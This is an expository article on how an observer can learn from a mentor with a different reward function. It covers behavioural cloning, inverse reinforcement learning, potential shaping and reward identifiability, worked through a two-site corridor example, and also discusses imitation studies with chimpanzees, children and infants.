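# Learning from a Mentor with Different Objectives: Copying a Policy and Pursuing a Reward

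## The setting: an observer, a mentor and two reward functions

Learning from a mentor means acquiring a skill by watching an agent that already has it, which can spare the learner much of the trial and error of learning alone. An agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. The agent that watches is the observer, and the one it watches is the mentor. A mentor can be any agent whose behaviour an observer can learn from, including one that is unaware of the observer or would prefer not to help. Many machine learning methods assume that the mentor and observer have the same objective, so that the observer does well by copying the mentor. When their objectives differ, copying the mentor may not serve the observer's own objective.

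A driver who has just arrived in a strange city can learn useful things by following a local car, such as which lane keeps moving and where the road narrows. But if the local driver is going home and the newcomer wants the railway station, following all the way leads to the wrong place. Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, use a self-driving car as the motivating example for a general method of learning from agents that pursue other goals. The car can watch many human drivers with their own preferences and destinations, but it cannot see what those drivers are after, and they have no incentive to teach it. It should not copy them directly, but their behaviour probably depends on features of the road that also matter to the car. The problem is to decide what a learner should take from an agent with a different goal.

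### A corridor with two sites

A small artificial world makes the question exact. In it, a corridor leads to a junction, with site A to the left and site B to the right. An agent that reaches a site stays there permanently and receives a reward at every step. The corridor and the junction give no reward.

The usual mathematical model of such a world is a Markov decision process, which describes step-by-step choices whose outcomes may be uncertain. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of this model. A state contains everything about the agent's situation that is relevant to what happens next; in the corridor, it is the agent's position. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as walking on or turning left. The transition model, or dynamics, gives the probability of reaching each next state after each action.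 In the corridor these probabilities are all 0 or 1, because a left turn always leads to A. On an icy road they would lie between 0 and 1, because a driver who brakes may stop or slide. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A reward function defines an agent's objective by giving the number the agent receives in each state. (In the textbook's version, the number can also depend on the action.) The observer and the mentor share the building's states, actions and transition model, but have different reward functions. The mentor receives 1 per step at A and 0.9 at B, while the observer receives 0.9 per step at A and 1 at B. Each would be nearly as well off at the other's preferred site.

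A policy is a rule that determines which action an agent takes in each state. For example, "walk to the junction, turn left, stay" is a policy. Some policies are random and assign a probability to each action. Neither kind of policy specifies rewards, so two agents with different objectives could follow the same one.

A policy's value is a single number that can be compared with the values of other policies. It is the expected sum of discounted future rewards from following the policy, where "expected" means averaged over any randomness in the transition model. Discounting multiplies a reward by the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The corridor's discount factor is 0.9, so a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size, one two steps away for 0.81, and one ten steps away for about 0.35. A factor of 0 would make an agent care only about the present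 step, while a factor near 1 gives the distant future almost full weight. Keeping the factor below 1 also keeps the total finite when an agent stays at its site forever.

From the step on which it arrives at A, the mentor collects a discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ..., which sums to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The Bellman equation gives the same answer more quickly. By this equation, the value of a state under a policy equals the reward there plus the discount factor times the expected value of the next state. At A the next state is A again, so V = 1 + 0.9V, and V = 10.

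An observer that copies the mentor walks the same corridor, makes the same turn and stays at the same site, but its reward there is 0.9 per step. Its value satisfies V = 0.9 + 0.9V, so V = 9. If it had turned right, it would have received 1 per step, for a value of 10.

| Policy | Value under the mentor's reward function | Value under the observer's reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left, stay at A | 10 | 9 |
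| Turn right, stay at B | 9 | 10 |
| Never leave the corridor | 0 | 0 |

In the first row the policy is the same in both columns, down to the last step. Only the reward function differs. A policy therefore has no value by itself, and a phrase such as "the mentor's policy is good" is incomplete until it names the agent for whom it is good. Price and Boutilier (2003), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, write the mixed case as an equation:

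Vₘ(s) = Rₒ(s) + γ Σₜ Prₘ(s, t) Vₘ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor, Prₘ(s, t) is the probability that the mentor moves from state s to state t, and Rₒ is the observer's reward function. Vₘ is therefore the value of the mentor's behavior under the observer's rewards. If the observer can do whatever the mentor does, its best achievable value is at least Vₘ, because it can always copy the mentor. In the corridor, the observer's best value is 10 and Vₘ is 9.

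Values in the table can be compared within a column but not between columns, because the two reward functions have no common scale. If every reward in the mentor's function doubled, the mentor's value at A would become 20, but its best policy would stay the same. Copying therefore loses the observer 1, the difference between the 10 and the 9 in its own column, regardless of the mentor's value.

Discounting from an earlier step lowers both values but doesn't change their order. Three steps before arrival, every later reward is multiplied by an extra 0.729, so going to B is worth 7.29 to the observer and going to A is worth 6.561. The copy still earns nine tenths of the best available value. All of the loss comes from the junction, because both agents want to keep walking everywhere in the corridor. The junction is a disputed state, meaning a state where the mentor's best action differs from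 the observer's.

Price and Boutilier's observer knows its reward function but not its transition model. They defend this assumption on practical grounds, since a designer can often state in advance which situations are good but may find it much harder to describe how the environment behaves or what the best policy is. As they point out, an agent that knows its own decision problem and can solve it has no use for a mentor. An observer that knew the whole layout here would simply go right. An observer that starts at the mouth of the corridor without that knowledge can learn by watching the mentor that the corridor leads somewhere and that A lies to the left. It learns nothing about the right-hand passage, because the mentor never goes there. Copying the mentor yields a value of 9, far better than the 0 for standing still, and the observer has no direct evidence yet that anything better exists.

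### Copying the behaviour or inferring the reward

Machine learning has two standard ways of learning from a mentor's recorded behaviour. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) distinguish them by whether the learner tries to work out how the mentor performs a task or why it behaves as it does.

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce the mentor's action in each observed state. Gammelli and colleagues describe a procedure in which an engineer collects pairs of states and actions from the mentor, chooses a type of model, such as a neural network, and adjusts it until its predicted actions match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The procedure uses no reward function. The method is simple and widely applicable, but small errors can lead the learner into states that the mentor rarely or never visited, where it has little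 data to guide it and may make further errors.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to explain why an agent behaves as it does. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and finds a policy by trial and error. Most algorithms alternate between adjusting a guess at the reward function and computing a policy that does well under that guess, until the process settles. Many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so each algorithm needs a further principle for choosing among them.

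Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between copying a policy and inferring a reward with a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A robot that copies the expert's policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection and may fail at one the expert never reached. A robot that infers the reward could learn that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and look for such roads in districts the expert never entered. This advantage depends on the robot and the expert both wanting a fast journey.

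In the corridor that condition fails, and the advantage largely disappears. The clone learns to turn left at the junction. An ideal inverse learner infers that the mentor prefers A to B, but if it then pursues the inferred reward, it also turns left and earns 9 under the observer's reward function. The inferred reward function explains why the mentor turns left but doesn't give the observer a reason of its own to do so. An observer with a different objective benefits from inverse reinforcement learning only if it keeps the two reward functions separate and treats the mentor's as a fact about the mentor.

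*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) points out that a learner can match the reward of a demonstrator (another word for mentor) without matching the distribution of its behaviour, even when both have the same objective. For instance, if a question has several correct answers, a learner can score full marks without giving each answer as often as the demonstrator does. The paper's guarantee relies on an assumption about the class of possible reward functions, and its method is neither cloning nor maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. The corridor example shows that when the observer has its own reward function, copying the mentor exactly does not guarantee that the observer will do well.

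### Where the question came from

The issue seldom arose in early behavioural cloning experiments, because the human and the machine had the same task. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) built autopilots from the logged actions of people using a flight simulator. Bain and Sammut (2001) give the details in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*. Three people flew 30 flights each, following the same plan every time: take off, climb to 2,000 feet, level out, turn right, turn back towards the runway, line up, descend and land. The logs contained about 90,000 events. A program used them to derive decision trees, or nested if-then rules, that set the elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps according to the state of the aircraft. Each pilot's data produced a separate autopilot, because different pilots can fly the same plan in different ways.

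When tested on that same plan, the autopilot flew it rather smoothly, apparently because the program had pruned away the pilots' slips and inconsistencies. A copy can therefore improve on its mentor, though in this case it did so by a standard they shared. Bain and Sammut also noted that the rules had "no representation of goals" and that a clone could fail entirely in a situation outside its training data. To address this brittleness, they proposed learning the goals separately from the actions that achieve them, but these were still the pilot's goals.

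Price and Boutilier (2003) note that behavioural cloning assumes that the observer and mentor share a reward function and abilities, and that the observer has a full record of the mentor's actions. They had dropped the first assumption in *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (1999), where the mentor and observer have the same set of states but their reward functions are not assumed to be "related in any specific way". The observer sees the mentor move from state to state but does not see which actions it chose. For example, if a mentor in a noisy grid tries to go north but slips east, the observer sees only the move east. The observer uses these transitions to improve its estimates of how the environment works, and it can decide for itself whether imitation is worthwhile.

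Price and Boutilier had practical reasons for requiring so little cooperation from the mentor. Programs written by different developers may have no common language for exchanging lessons, and some agents compete or gain nothing by helping. To keep the problem manageable, the researchers also assumed that neither agent's actions affect the other's movements or rewards, which excludes much of what happens on a real road. Within those limits, they expected a mentor to be more useful the closer its objectives were to the observer's, but they did not require the objectives to be close for the observer to learn from it.

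## What an observer can take over: actions, outcomes, goals or information

An observer can learn several things from a mentor that walks down the corridor, turns left and stays at A. It could learn to make the same movements or to end up in the same place. It could come to want for itself what the mentor wants, or to want the mentor to have it. It could also learn only the building's layout. Words like "imitate" cover all of these, and in an easy case some of them produce the same behaviour.

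| What the observer takes | What it then tries to do | What it does in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| The mentor's actions | Make the same movements in the same situations | Walks to the junction and turns left |
| The outcome | Reach the state the mentor reached, by any means | Goes to A |
| The mentor's goal, adopted | Get for itself what the mentor gets for itself | Goes to A, which it now prefers |
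| The mentor's goal, served | Get the mentor what the mentor wants | Helps the mentor reach A |
| Information only | Pursue its own reward, knowing more | Goes to B, if it can find it |

Behavioural cloning copies the mentor's actions. Psychologists use the term "emulation" for reproducing the mentor's outcome by whatever actions work. In the plain corridor, an observer makes the same trip to A whether it takes over the mentor's actions, outcome or goal, so a bystander could not tell which it had taken over. The trip is worth 9 under the observer's original reward function.

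An observer that serves the mentor's goal has nothing to do there, because neither agent can affect the other. It can help if the left passage has a door that opens only while someone at the junction holds it. The observer then stops at the junction and holds the door until the mentor is through. After that, the mentor's goal gives the observer no reason to go to one site rather than the other.

An observer that takes only information keeps its own reward function. It now knows that A lies to the left and would be worth 9, and it has to decide whether to look to the right first. Suppose that a dead end on the right would add two steps, reducing the value of A to 9 × 0.81 = 7.29. If p is the chance of finding B on the right, looking there first is worth 10p + 7.29(1 − p), which exceeds 9 when p is above about 0.63. The mentor's preference for A does not enter this calculation. According to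 *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, a copier learns only what the other agent tends to do, while an observer that works out what the actions reveal about the environment can learn even from an agent with very different preferences.

### Wanting coffee and wanting someone else to have it

An example from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows the difference between adopting a person's goal and serving it. Suppose a robot is meant to help people by pursuing the reward function it infers from their behaviour. People's behaviour in the morning often shows that they want coffee, so the robot would end up wanting coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this flaw obvious and easy to fix. In their view, the robot should always aim to optimise reward for the human, and should get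 better at this as it learns the human's reward function. They build a cooperative game on this objective, in which the human also has a reason to teach.

The mistake comes from not specifying whose coffee the reward function refers to. Let h be 1 if the human has coffee and 0 otherwise, and define r the same way for the robot. The human's reward is h. A robot that serves the human's goal also receives h, whereas one that adopts the goal as its own receives r. Both robots have correctly learned that the human likes coffee, but if there is one cup left, the first gives it to the human and the second keeps it.

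An observer should sometimes adopt the mentor's goal. The textbook robot that learned from an expert driver to prefer fast roads should look for them on its own journey. An apprentice usually needs to adopt the mentor's goal, while an assistant needs to help the mentor achieve it. The observer cannot tell from the mentor's behaviour which of these roles it is supposed to have.

This distinction is close to one in moral philosophy between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. Thomas Nagel set it out in his 1979 lectures *The Limits of Objectivity*, printed in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, using terms he took from Derek Parfit. A reason is agent-relative if its general form contains an essential reference to the person who has it, and agent-neutral if it does not. If something would be in a person's own interest, that person has an agent-relative reason to want it. If it would reduce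 the amount of misery in the world, anyone has an agent-neutral reason to want it. In Nagel's example, when something is in Jones's interest but against Smith's, Jones has a reason to want it to happen, and Smith has "the same reason" to want it not to happen.

The human and the robot that wants its own coffee are like Jones and Smith. Each follows the rule "get coffee for yourself", so they compete for the last cup. Saying that two agents have the same reward function can therefore mean either that they follow the same rule or that they want the same state of the world. These meanings differ only when the goal refers to the agent. If a mentor wants the plants in the hall to be watered, no matter by whom, an observer that adopts the goal and one that serves it both want the plants watered.

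The aim of serving a mentor can be agent-relative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains the term by comparing two reasons for phoning a friend. The reason that the call would make someone happy is agent-neutral, since a stranger's happiness would count just as much, while the reason that it would make the caller's own friend happy is agent-relative. A household robot built to serve its own owner has an agent-relative aim. If two such robots had different owners who both wanted the only cup of coffee, the robots would compete for it, even though neither wants coffee for itself. The entry also quotes Parfit's test of whether a theory gives all agents common aims or gives "to different agents, different aims".

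Nagel's account also allows for an observer that takes only information. He argues that a person who accepts that something has agent-relative value only has to believe that someone suitably placed has a reason to pursue it, and need not want other people to act on that reason. Similarly, an observer can accept that the mentor has a reason to go to A without wanting to go there or caring whether the mentor arrives. The parallel is limited because Nagel is discussing what people have reason to do, while a reward function only specifies what an agent pursues.

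### Cases that separate the five

Suppose a fallen shelf blocks the left passage, there is another route to A, and the observer now knows the whole building. If it took over the mentor's actions, it turns left and stops at the shelf, with a value of 0. If it took over the outcome, it goes to A by the other route, however long that is. If it took over the mentor's goal, it compares A and B by the mentor's reward function. When the other route to A is one step longer than the walk to B, A is worth 10 × 0.9 = 9, the same as B. When it is two steps longer, A is worth only 8.1, so the observer goes to B, as the mentor would.

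So the best policy for one reward function can change with the environment. For the mentor, turning left is best when the passage is open, but turning right is best when the shelf is in place and the detour is long enough. Turning right is then also best for the observer, who always preferred B, so the same policy can be best under different reward functions. The junction is no longer a disputed state, although neither agent's preferences have changed. An observer that serves the mentor would try to clear the shelf.

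Now suppose that the passage to A is clear but ends in a flight of steps, and the observer is a robot on wheels. It can't climb, so it can't copy the mentor's actions, but it can still reach the same outcome if there is a ramp. *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* (Tennie, Call and Tomasello, 2010) used a similar mismatch to isolate what chimpanzees learn from results alone. A peanut lay out of reach in a tube and would float up if the tube filled with water. In one condition, a person poured the water in from a bottle. The chimpanzees had to carry water in their mouths and spit it into the tube, so the demonstration showed them the result without a method they could copy.

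Even an observer that wants only information can be misled if its body differs from the mentor's, because watching shows it only what the mentor can do. The wheeled robot sees the mentor get from the junction to A and may conclude that it can do so too. In Price and Boutilier's approach, the observer tests whether it can reproduce a transition it has seen. If it can't, it may look for a short detour that leads back to the mentor's path.

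Robotics researchers have begun to test how well robots perform when they can copy less of what they are shown. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) show a robot a video of a person doing a task, then place it in a scene that matches the video to one of four degrees. In their example, the person makes tea by steeping a tea bag. At the first level, the scene is the same and the robot can repeat the motion. At the second, the tea bag has been moved, so the robot must reach the same end state by a different motion. At the third, loose leaves replace the bag, and only the task of making tea carries over. At the fourth, there is no tea, and the robot has to serve the same purpose by mixing matcha powder. The robot isn't told which level it faces, so it must work out how much of the demonstration still applies.

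Zhou and colleagues tested nine current models. Performance held steady over the first three levels and collapsed at the fourth, where a different kind of object has to serve the same purpose. Every model succeeded less than 13 per cent of the time on tasks it had not trained on, although fine-tuning on ten paired human and robot demonstrations brought large gains for models already trained on the project's dataset. The robots can therefore handle considerable change in the scene as long as the demonstrated kind of object is present. At every level, the benchmark scores the robot by the person's purpose and never gives it a competing one.

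If the mentor comes to prefer B, an observer that took over the mentor's actions, outcome or goal on an earlier day still goes to A. The one that adopted the goal now has a preference that the mentor has dropped. An observer that serves the mentor should switch to holding a door on the right, provided that it finds out about the change. This follows from the objective that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state in words, which is reward for the human. Their formal model is narrower, because it fixes the human's reward parameters at the start and the robot only learns what they are. An observer that took only information doesn't need to change anything, since the building is the same.

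Finally, the mentor may do things that have no effect. Suppose it taps the wall twice at the junction before it turns left. An observer that copies the taps spends two extra steps, which lowers the value of going to A from 9 to 7.29. It would do better to skip the taps if it knew they did nothing, but they might release a lock. If the observer knows only about A and has a single try, and q is the probability that the taps are needed, then skipping them is worth 9(1 − q), so copying them is better whenever q is above 0.19. An observer that doesn't understand how the mentor's method works can therefore have a good reason to copy all of it, and that reason should disappear once it can see the mechanism.

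### Chimpanzees, children and the puzzle box

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested almost exactly this prediction. They define imitation, in contrast to emulation, as copying some of the form of the actions themselves. Their puzzle box had a hole in the top, behind a bolt, and a hole in the front, behind a door. The front hole led to a tube containing a reward. A person first removed the bolt and pushed a stick into the top hole, where it only hit a barrier, then opened the door and used the stick to pull the reward out through the front. One version of the box was opaque, and the other was clear, so that an observer could see that the stick in the top hole did not reach the reward.

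Horner and Whiten tested 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four from nurseries in Scotland. Each had three tries with one box and then three with the other, and half of each group began with the opaque box. The researchers measured the share of all stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| Median share of insertions into the useless hole | Opaque box | Clear box |
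|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees behaved much as expected from the calculation about the taps. They copied the useless step when the box was opaque and they could not see what the step did, but mostly left it out when the box was clear. Those that started with the clear box also left the step out with the opaque one, apparently because they had already learned how the box worked. In separate tests, the same animals usually chose a rake that could touch the food over one that could not, and a box without a barrier over one with a barrier, so they knew enough to recognize that the top hole was useless.

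The chimpanzees still tended to copy how the demonstrator opened the door, though lifting and sliding it worked equally well. Those that had seen it lifted used lifting for a median of 96 per cent of their openings, against 33 per cent for those that had seen it slid. So a single animal could ignore one part of a demonstration and copy the form of another.

The children kept using the top hole whether or not they could see inside. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* calls this overimitation, meaning a failure to leave out unnecessary actions. Ignorance is a poor explanation, because other experiments show that children of this age can tell which steps in a procedure matter. Horner and Whiten suggest that children attend more to what people do than to the results, are more sensitive to convention, and may take a repeated action to be intentional. In an earlier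 study by Want and Harris, three-year-olds did leave out useless actions, but the demonstrator had said "Oops" after those actions.

In a pilot study, children told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying. So in the main experiment she told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and left the room during their tries. They still copied. If a child believes that doing it the demonstrator's way is part of the task, then the useless step is part of the goal the child has taken on, and copying it isn't a mistake. The groups were small, with six chimpanzees or eight children starting on each box. The demonstrator and the observers were all after the reward in the box, so the experiment separates actions from outcomes but not one agent's goals from another's. Later experiments with adults gave the demonstrator and the observer different rewards.

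### Infants and the head-operated lamp

If observers reason about why a mentor acts as it does, they should copy an odd action more often when the mentor chose it freely. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király tested this in 2002 with 14-month-old infants. An adult switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. For some infants her hands were free. For others she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69 per cent of the first group used their own heads, compared with 21 per cent of the second. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012) later repeated and extended the study.

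Gergely, Bekkering and Király concluded that the infants had judged whether the action was a sensible way to achieve the goal. An adult who uses her head when her hands are free must have some reason to, so she is worth copying. But if her hands are full she has no choice, and an infant whose hands are free can press the lamp by hand. On this reading, one-year-olds infer the mentor's goal, notice the constraints on her, and then choose their own means.

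Beisert and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. An adult wrapped to the neck in a blanket is a strange sight, and infants who stare at the blanket may take in less of what she does with her head. The researchers tested 58 infants in four conditions. The two original conditions gave similar results to before, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. In the third, the adult was already wrapped in the blanket during a five-minute warm-up, so that the infants could get used to it. Her hands were just as occupied, and the infants had longer to notice this, but 11 of 15 copied her. In the fourth, her hands were free but two bright red smiley faces stood on the table, and 8 of 15 copied her.

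The warm-up result is strong evidence against the idea that infants were reasoning about her hands, since that account predicts little copying in that condition. The smiley-face result is much weaker evidence, because the rate of 53 per cent fell between those of the two original conditions and did not differ significantly from either. Beisert and colleagues say that their findings rule out the rational account, but this strong conclusion rests mainly on one group of 15 infants.

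Other researchers attribute the difference to posture. Infants rest their hands on the table when they lean forward to touch the lamp, so an adult who does the same may be easier to copy. The warm-up condition also counts against this explanation, because the adult's hands were under the blanket.

The original difference has not replicated consistently. Király and colleagues found it again in a later study, with 65 per cent of infants copying when the adult's hands were visible and 24 per cent when they were covered. But Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found no difference among 63 infants. Twelve of 26 copied when the hands were visible, and 17 of 37 when they were covered. The adult in that study gave no sign of being cold, so the infants may have lacked a cue that explained the blanket. In all of these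 experiments, most or all of the infants also pressed the lamp with their hands, so even those who copied the strange method had evidently learned that touching the lamp turned it on.

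## What behaviour reveals when the mentor's reward is unknown

An observer in the corridor sees the mentor turn left and stay at A. Before following the mentor again or getting in its way, the observer would benefit from knowing how far their goals overlap. But it can see only the mentor's behaviour, not its rewards, which are 1 per step at A and 0.9 per step at B.

Let r_A and r_B be the mentor's rewards per step at the two sites. Suppose the observer knows the layout and the discount factor of 0.9, and the mentor always acts optimally. Staying at A is worth 10r_A and staying at B is worth 10r_B, so turning left is optimal whenever r_A ≥ r_B. A left turn is therefore consistent with the true rewards of 1 and 0.9, but also with 1 and −100, or 0 and 0. The observer can conclude that the mentor either prefers A or is indifferent, but it can't tell whether the mentor would lose almost nothing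 or a great deal by going to B.

The zero reward function fits any observed behaviour because it gives every policy a value of 0, which makes every policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is true in every environment, so watching the agent in more environments never rules out zero reward. An agent with zero reward can behave exactly like one that wants something, so an algorithm that always recognises agents with zero reward must misjudge some agents that do want something.

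Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* suggests choosing the reward function that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, that gives 1 for A and 0 for B. This rules out the zero function, but it turns a mild preference into an extreme one. The observer would conclude that B is worthless to the mentor, when the mentor would in fact get nine tenths of its best value there.

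A mentor that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward. Researchers often model such a mentor as Boltzmann-rational, meaning it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's value and λ measures how noisy the choices are. From the junction, going to A is worth 9 to the mentor and going to B is worth 8.1. With λ = 1, it turns left, towards A, 71 per cent of the time. If B were worth nothing, it would turn right only about once in 8,000 visits. An observer that knows λ can therefore infer the strength of the preference from how often the mentor turns right.

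*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) generalises both results. An optimal policy that uses all the best actions determines the reward function only up to changes that leave the best actions the same. A Boltzmann-rational policy with known noise determines it more narrowly, up to potential shaping and changes that move reward among an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward.

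### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied how far a designer can alter a reward function without altering the best policy. Take any function φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. For every move from a state s to a state s′, add γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the additions is

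[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + ...

The term γφ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γφ(s₁) in the second, γ²φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on, so after n steps only γⁿφ(sₙ) − φ(s₀) remains. If the potentials are bounded, γⁿφ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows, which leaves −φ(s₀). This depends only on the agent's starting state, so every policy's value from that state shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

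In the corridor, let φ be 5 at A and 0 everywhere else. The step from the junction to A earns an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Staying at A earns 0.5 per step instead of 1, because the added term is 4.5 − 5 = −0.5.

| For the mentor | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from the junction to A | 0 | 4.5 |
| Each step at A | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each step at B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Value of going to A, from the junction | 9 | 9 |
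| Value of going to B, from the junction | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Under the shaped reward function, a step at B earns more than a step at A, but turning left is still best by the same margin. An observer that recovered this function and compared the two sites would conclude that the mentor prefers B, as the observer does. The earlier test, that r_A must be at least r_B, worked only under the assumption that moves earn nothing.

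Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any change to a reward function apart from potential shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number can change which policy is best in some environment. In a single known environment, many other changes leave the best policy the same, including the change of r_B from 0.9 to −100. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a reward function "trivial" if all policies have the same value under it. A reward of zero everywhere is trivial, and so is a shaping term on its own when the starting state is fixed.

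Shaping does no harm while the building stays the same. It causes problems when someone writes the shaped reward as a function of only the state and action, which is common practice, and then uses it in a changed building. Writing the reward this way requires averaging over the next states that the action leads to under the current transition model. For example, "Turn left at the junction" gets a reward of 4.5 because turning left currently leads to A.

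Suppose a shelf falls across the left passage and there is no other route to A, so turning left leaves an agent at the junction. With its true reward function, the mentor would turn right and collect 8.1. But the function of state and action still gives 4.5 for every left turn, so the best policy under it is to turn left into the shelf forever, for a value of 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45. A version that attaches the bonus to the move from the junction to A fits the mentor's original behaviour equally well, but it gives nothing for a failed left turn, so the best policy under that version is to go right.

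*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic models. People's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted to their old decisions may fail when a government uses it to predict the effects of a new policy. To predict what agents will do in new conditions, an observer needs to know the rewards they actually face, not just a reward function that reproduces their past choices.

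### Watching the same preferences in different settings

The shelf suggests a remedy, which is to watch the mentor before and after it falls. A change in the discount factor can help too. Suppose the observer can't tell whether the mentor wants to be at A or simply likes turning left. Let c be the reward for the turn itself and d the difference r_A − r_B. The advantage of turning left over turning right is then

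c + γd/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the advantage of turning left is c + 9d. A mentor that wants A (c = 0, d = 0.1) and one that likes left turns (c = 0.9, d = 0) both have an advantage of 0.9, so with λ = 1 both turn left 71 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.25, the advantage is c + d/3. The mentor that wants A then hardly cares about the future and turns left only 51 per cent of the time, while the one that likes left turns still turns left 71 per cent of the time.

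Cao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Their agent receives a bonus for varying its actions, in addition to its reward, and this leads it to choose with Boltzmann probabilities. They first show how much one policy leaves open. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, there is exactly one reward function f that produces the observed policy π and has v as its value function:

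f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and T gives the transition probabilities. The observer can estimate every term on the right-hand side except v, which it can choose freely. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward function has nk entries, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n unknowns, one per state.

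Suppose the observer sees two policies for the same reward function, under different discount factors or transition models. Each policy gives its own version of the equation, and both must produce the same f. If the settings differ enough, the two sets of equations determine f up to a constant added to every reward. Behaviour cannot reveal this constant because it has no effect on choices.

Cao and colleagues tested this in a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions, which has 50 reward entries and 10 unknowns. They gave a program the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95 and ran it from six random starting points. Each run found a reward function that reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but the rewards were wrong. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the program consistently recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.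 Since the program had perfect information in both cases, the failure with one policy didn't come from a shortage of data.

The proof assumes that the two settings share one reward function and that the noise level λ is known. If the settings are too alike, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the inferred rewards. An observer usually can't change how patient a mentor is, but it may be able to watch the same mentor in another building. Another option is to assume that rewards depend only on the state. This rules out a preference for left turns, and in some environments it makes one policy enough to infer the reward.

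Some popular methods avoid the ambiguity only by assuming something that is probably false. Cao and colleagues show that many algorithms based on maximum entropy, a standard way of modelling noisy behaviour, in effect assume that the mentor cares only about the present step. At the junction, such a method would attribute the left turns to a liking for turning left. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the full set of rewards that fit and narrows it by favouring simple ones, either sparse (with few nonzero entries) or of low rank (with a repetitive structure). How well this works depends on whether the mentor's rewards are simple. At the junction, a single reward of 0.1 at A and a single reward of 0.9 for turning left are equally sparse and fit equally well. The true function has rewards at both sites, so it is less sparse than either.

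### Learning from mentors that do badly

A second mentor can show how strong a preference is, even if it performs worse than the first. Suppose the second mentor has the same reward function but goes to B, and the observer knows that this choice earns at most 0.1 per step less than the best one. The first mentor's left turn shows that r_A − r_B is at least 0, and the second mentor's right turn shows that it is at most 0.1. The observer can conclude that the first mentor would be nearly as well off at B. It could not have learned this from the first mentor's trips to A alone, however many it saw.

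*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for any number of imperfect mentors that share a reward function. For each mentor, the observer needs an upper limit on how far the mentor's behaviour falls short of the best. The observer keeps only the reward functions under which every mentor stays within its limit. Adding a mentor never enlarges this set, and is certain to shrink it if the new mentor tries actions that no earlier mentor has tried and its limit is small compared with the share of time it spends on them.

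Kim and colleagues also prove that no mentor in the group has to be nearly optimal. A learner can still use the group to identify the reward functions that make the unseen best policy optimal, provided that each seriously wrong candidate would put some mentor over its limit. Experiments in a grid world and on fine-tuning language models agreed with the theory. However, the guarantees require knowing the correct limits in advance. A constant reward function also passes every test, as it did in Amin and Singh's work, so the method needs extra rules to exclude it.

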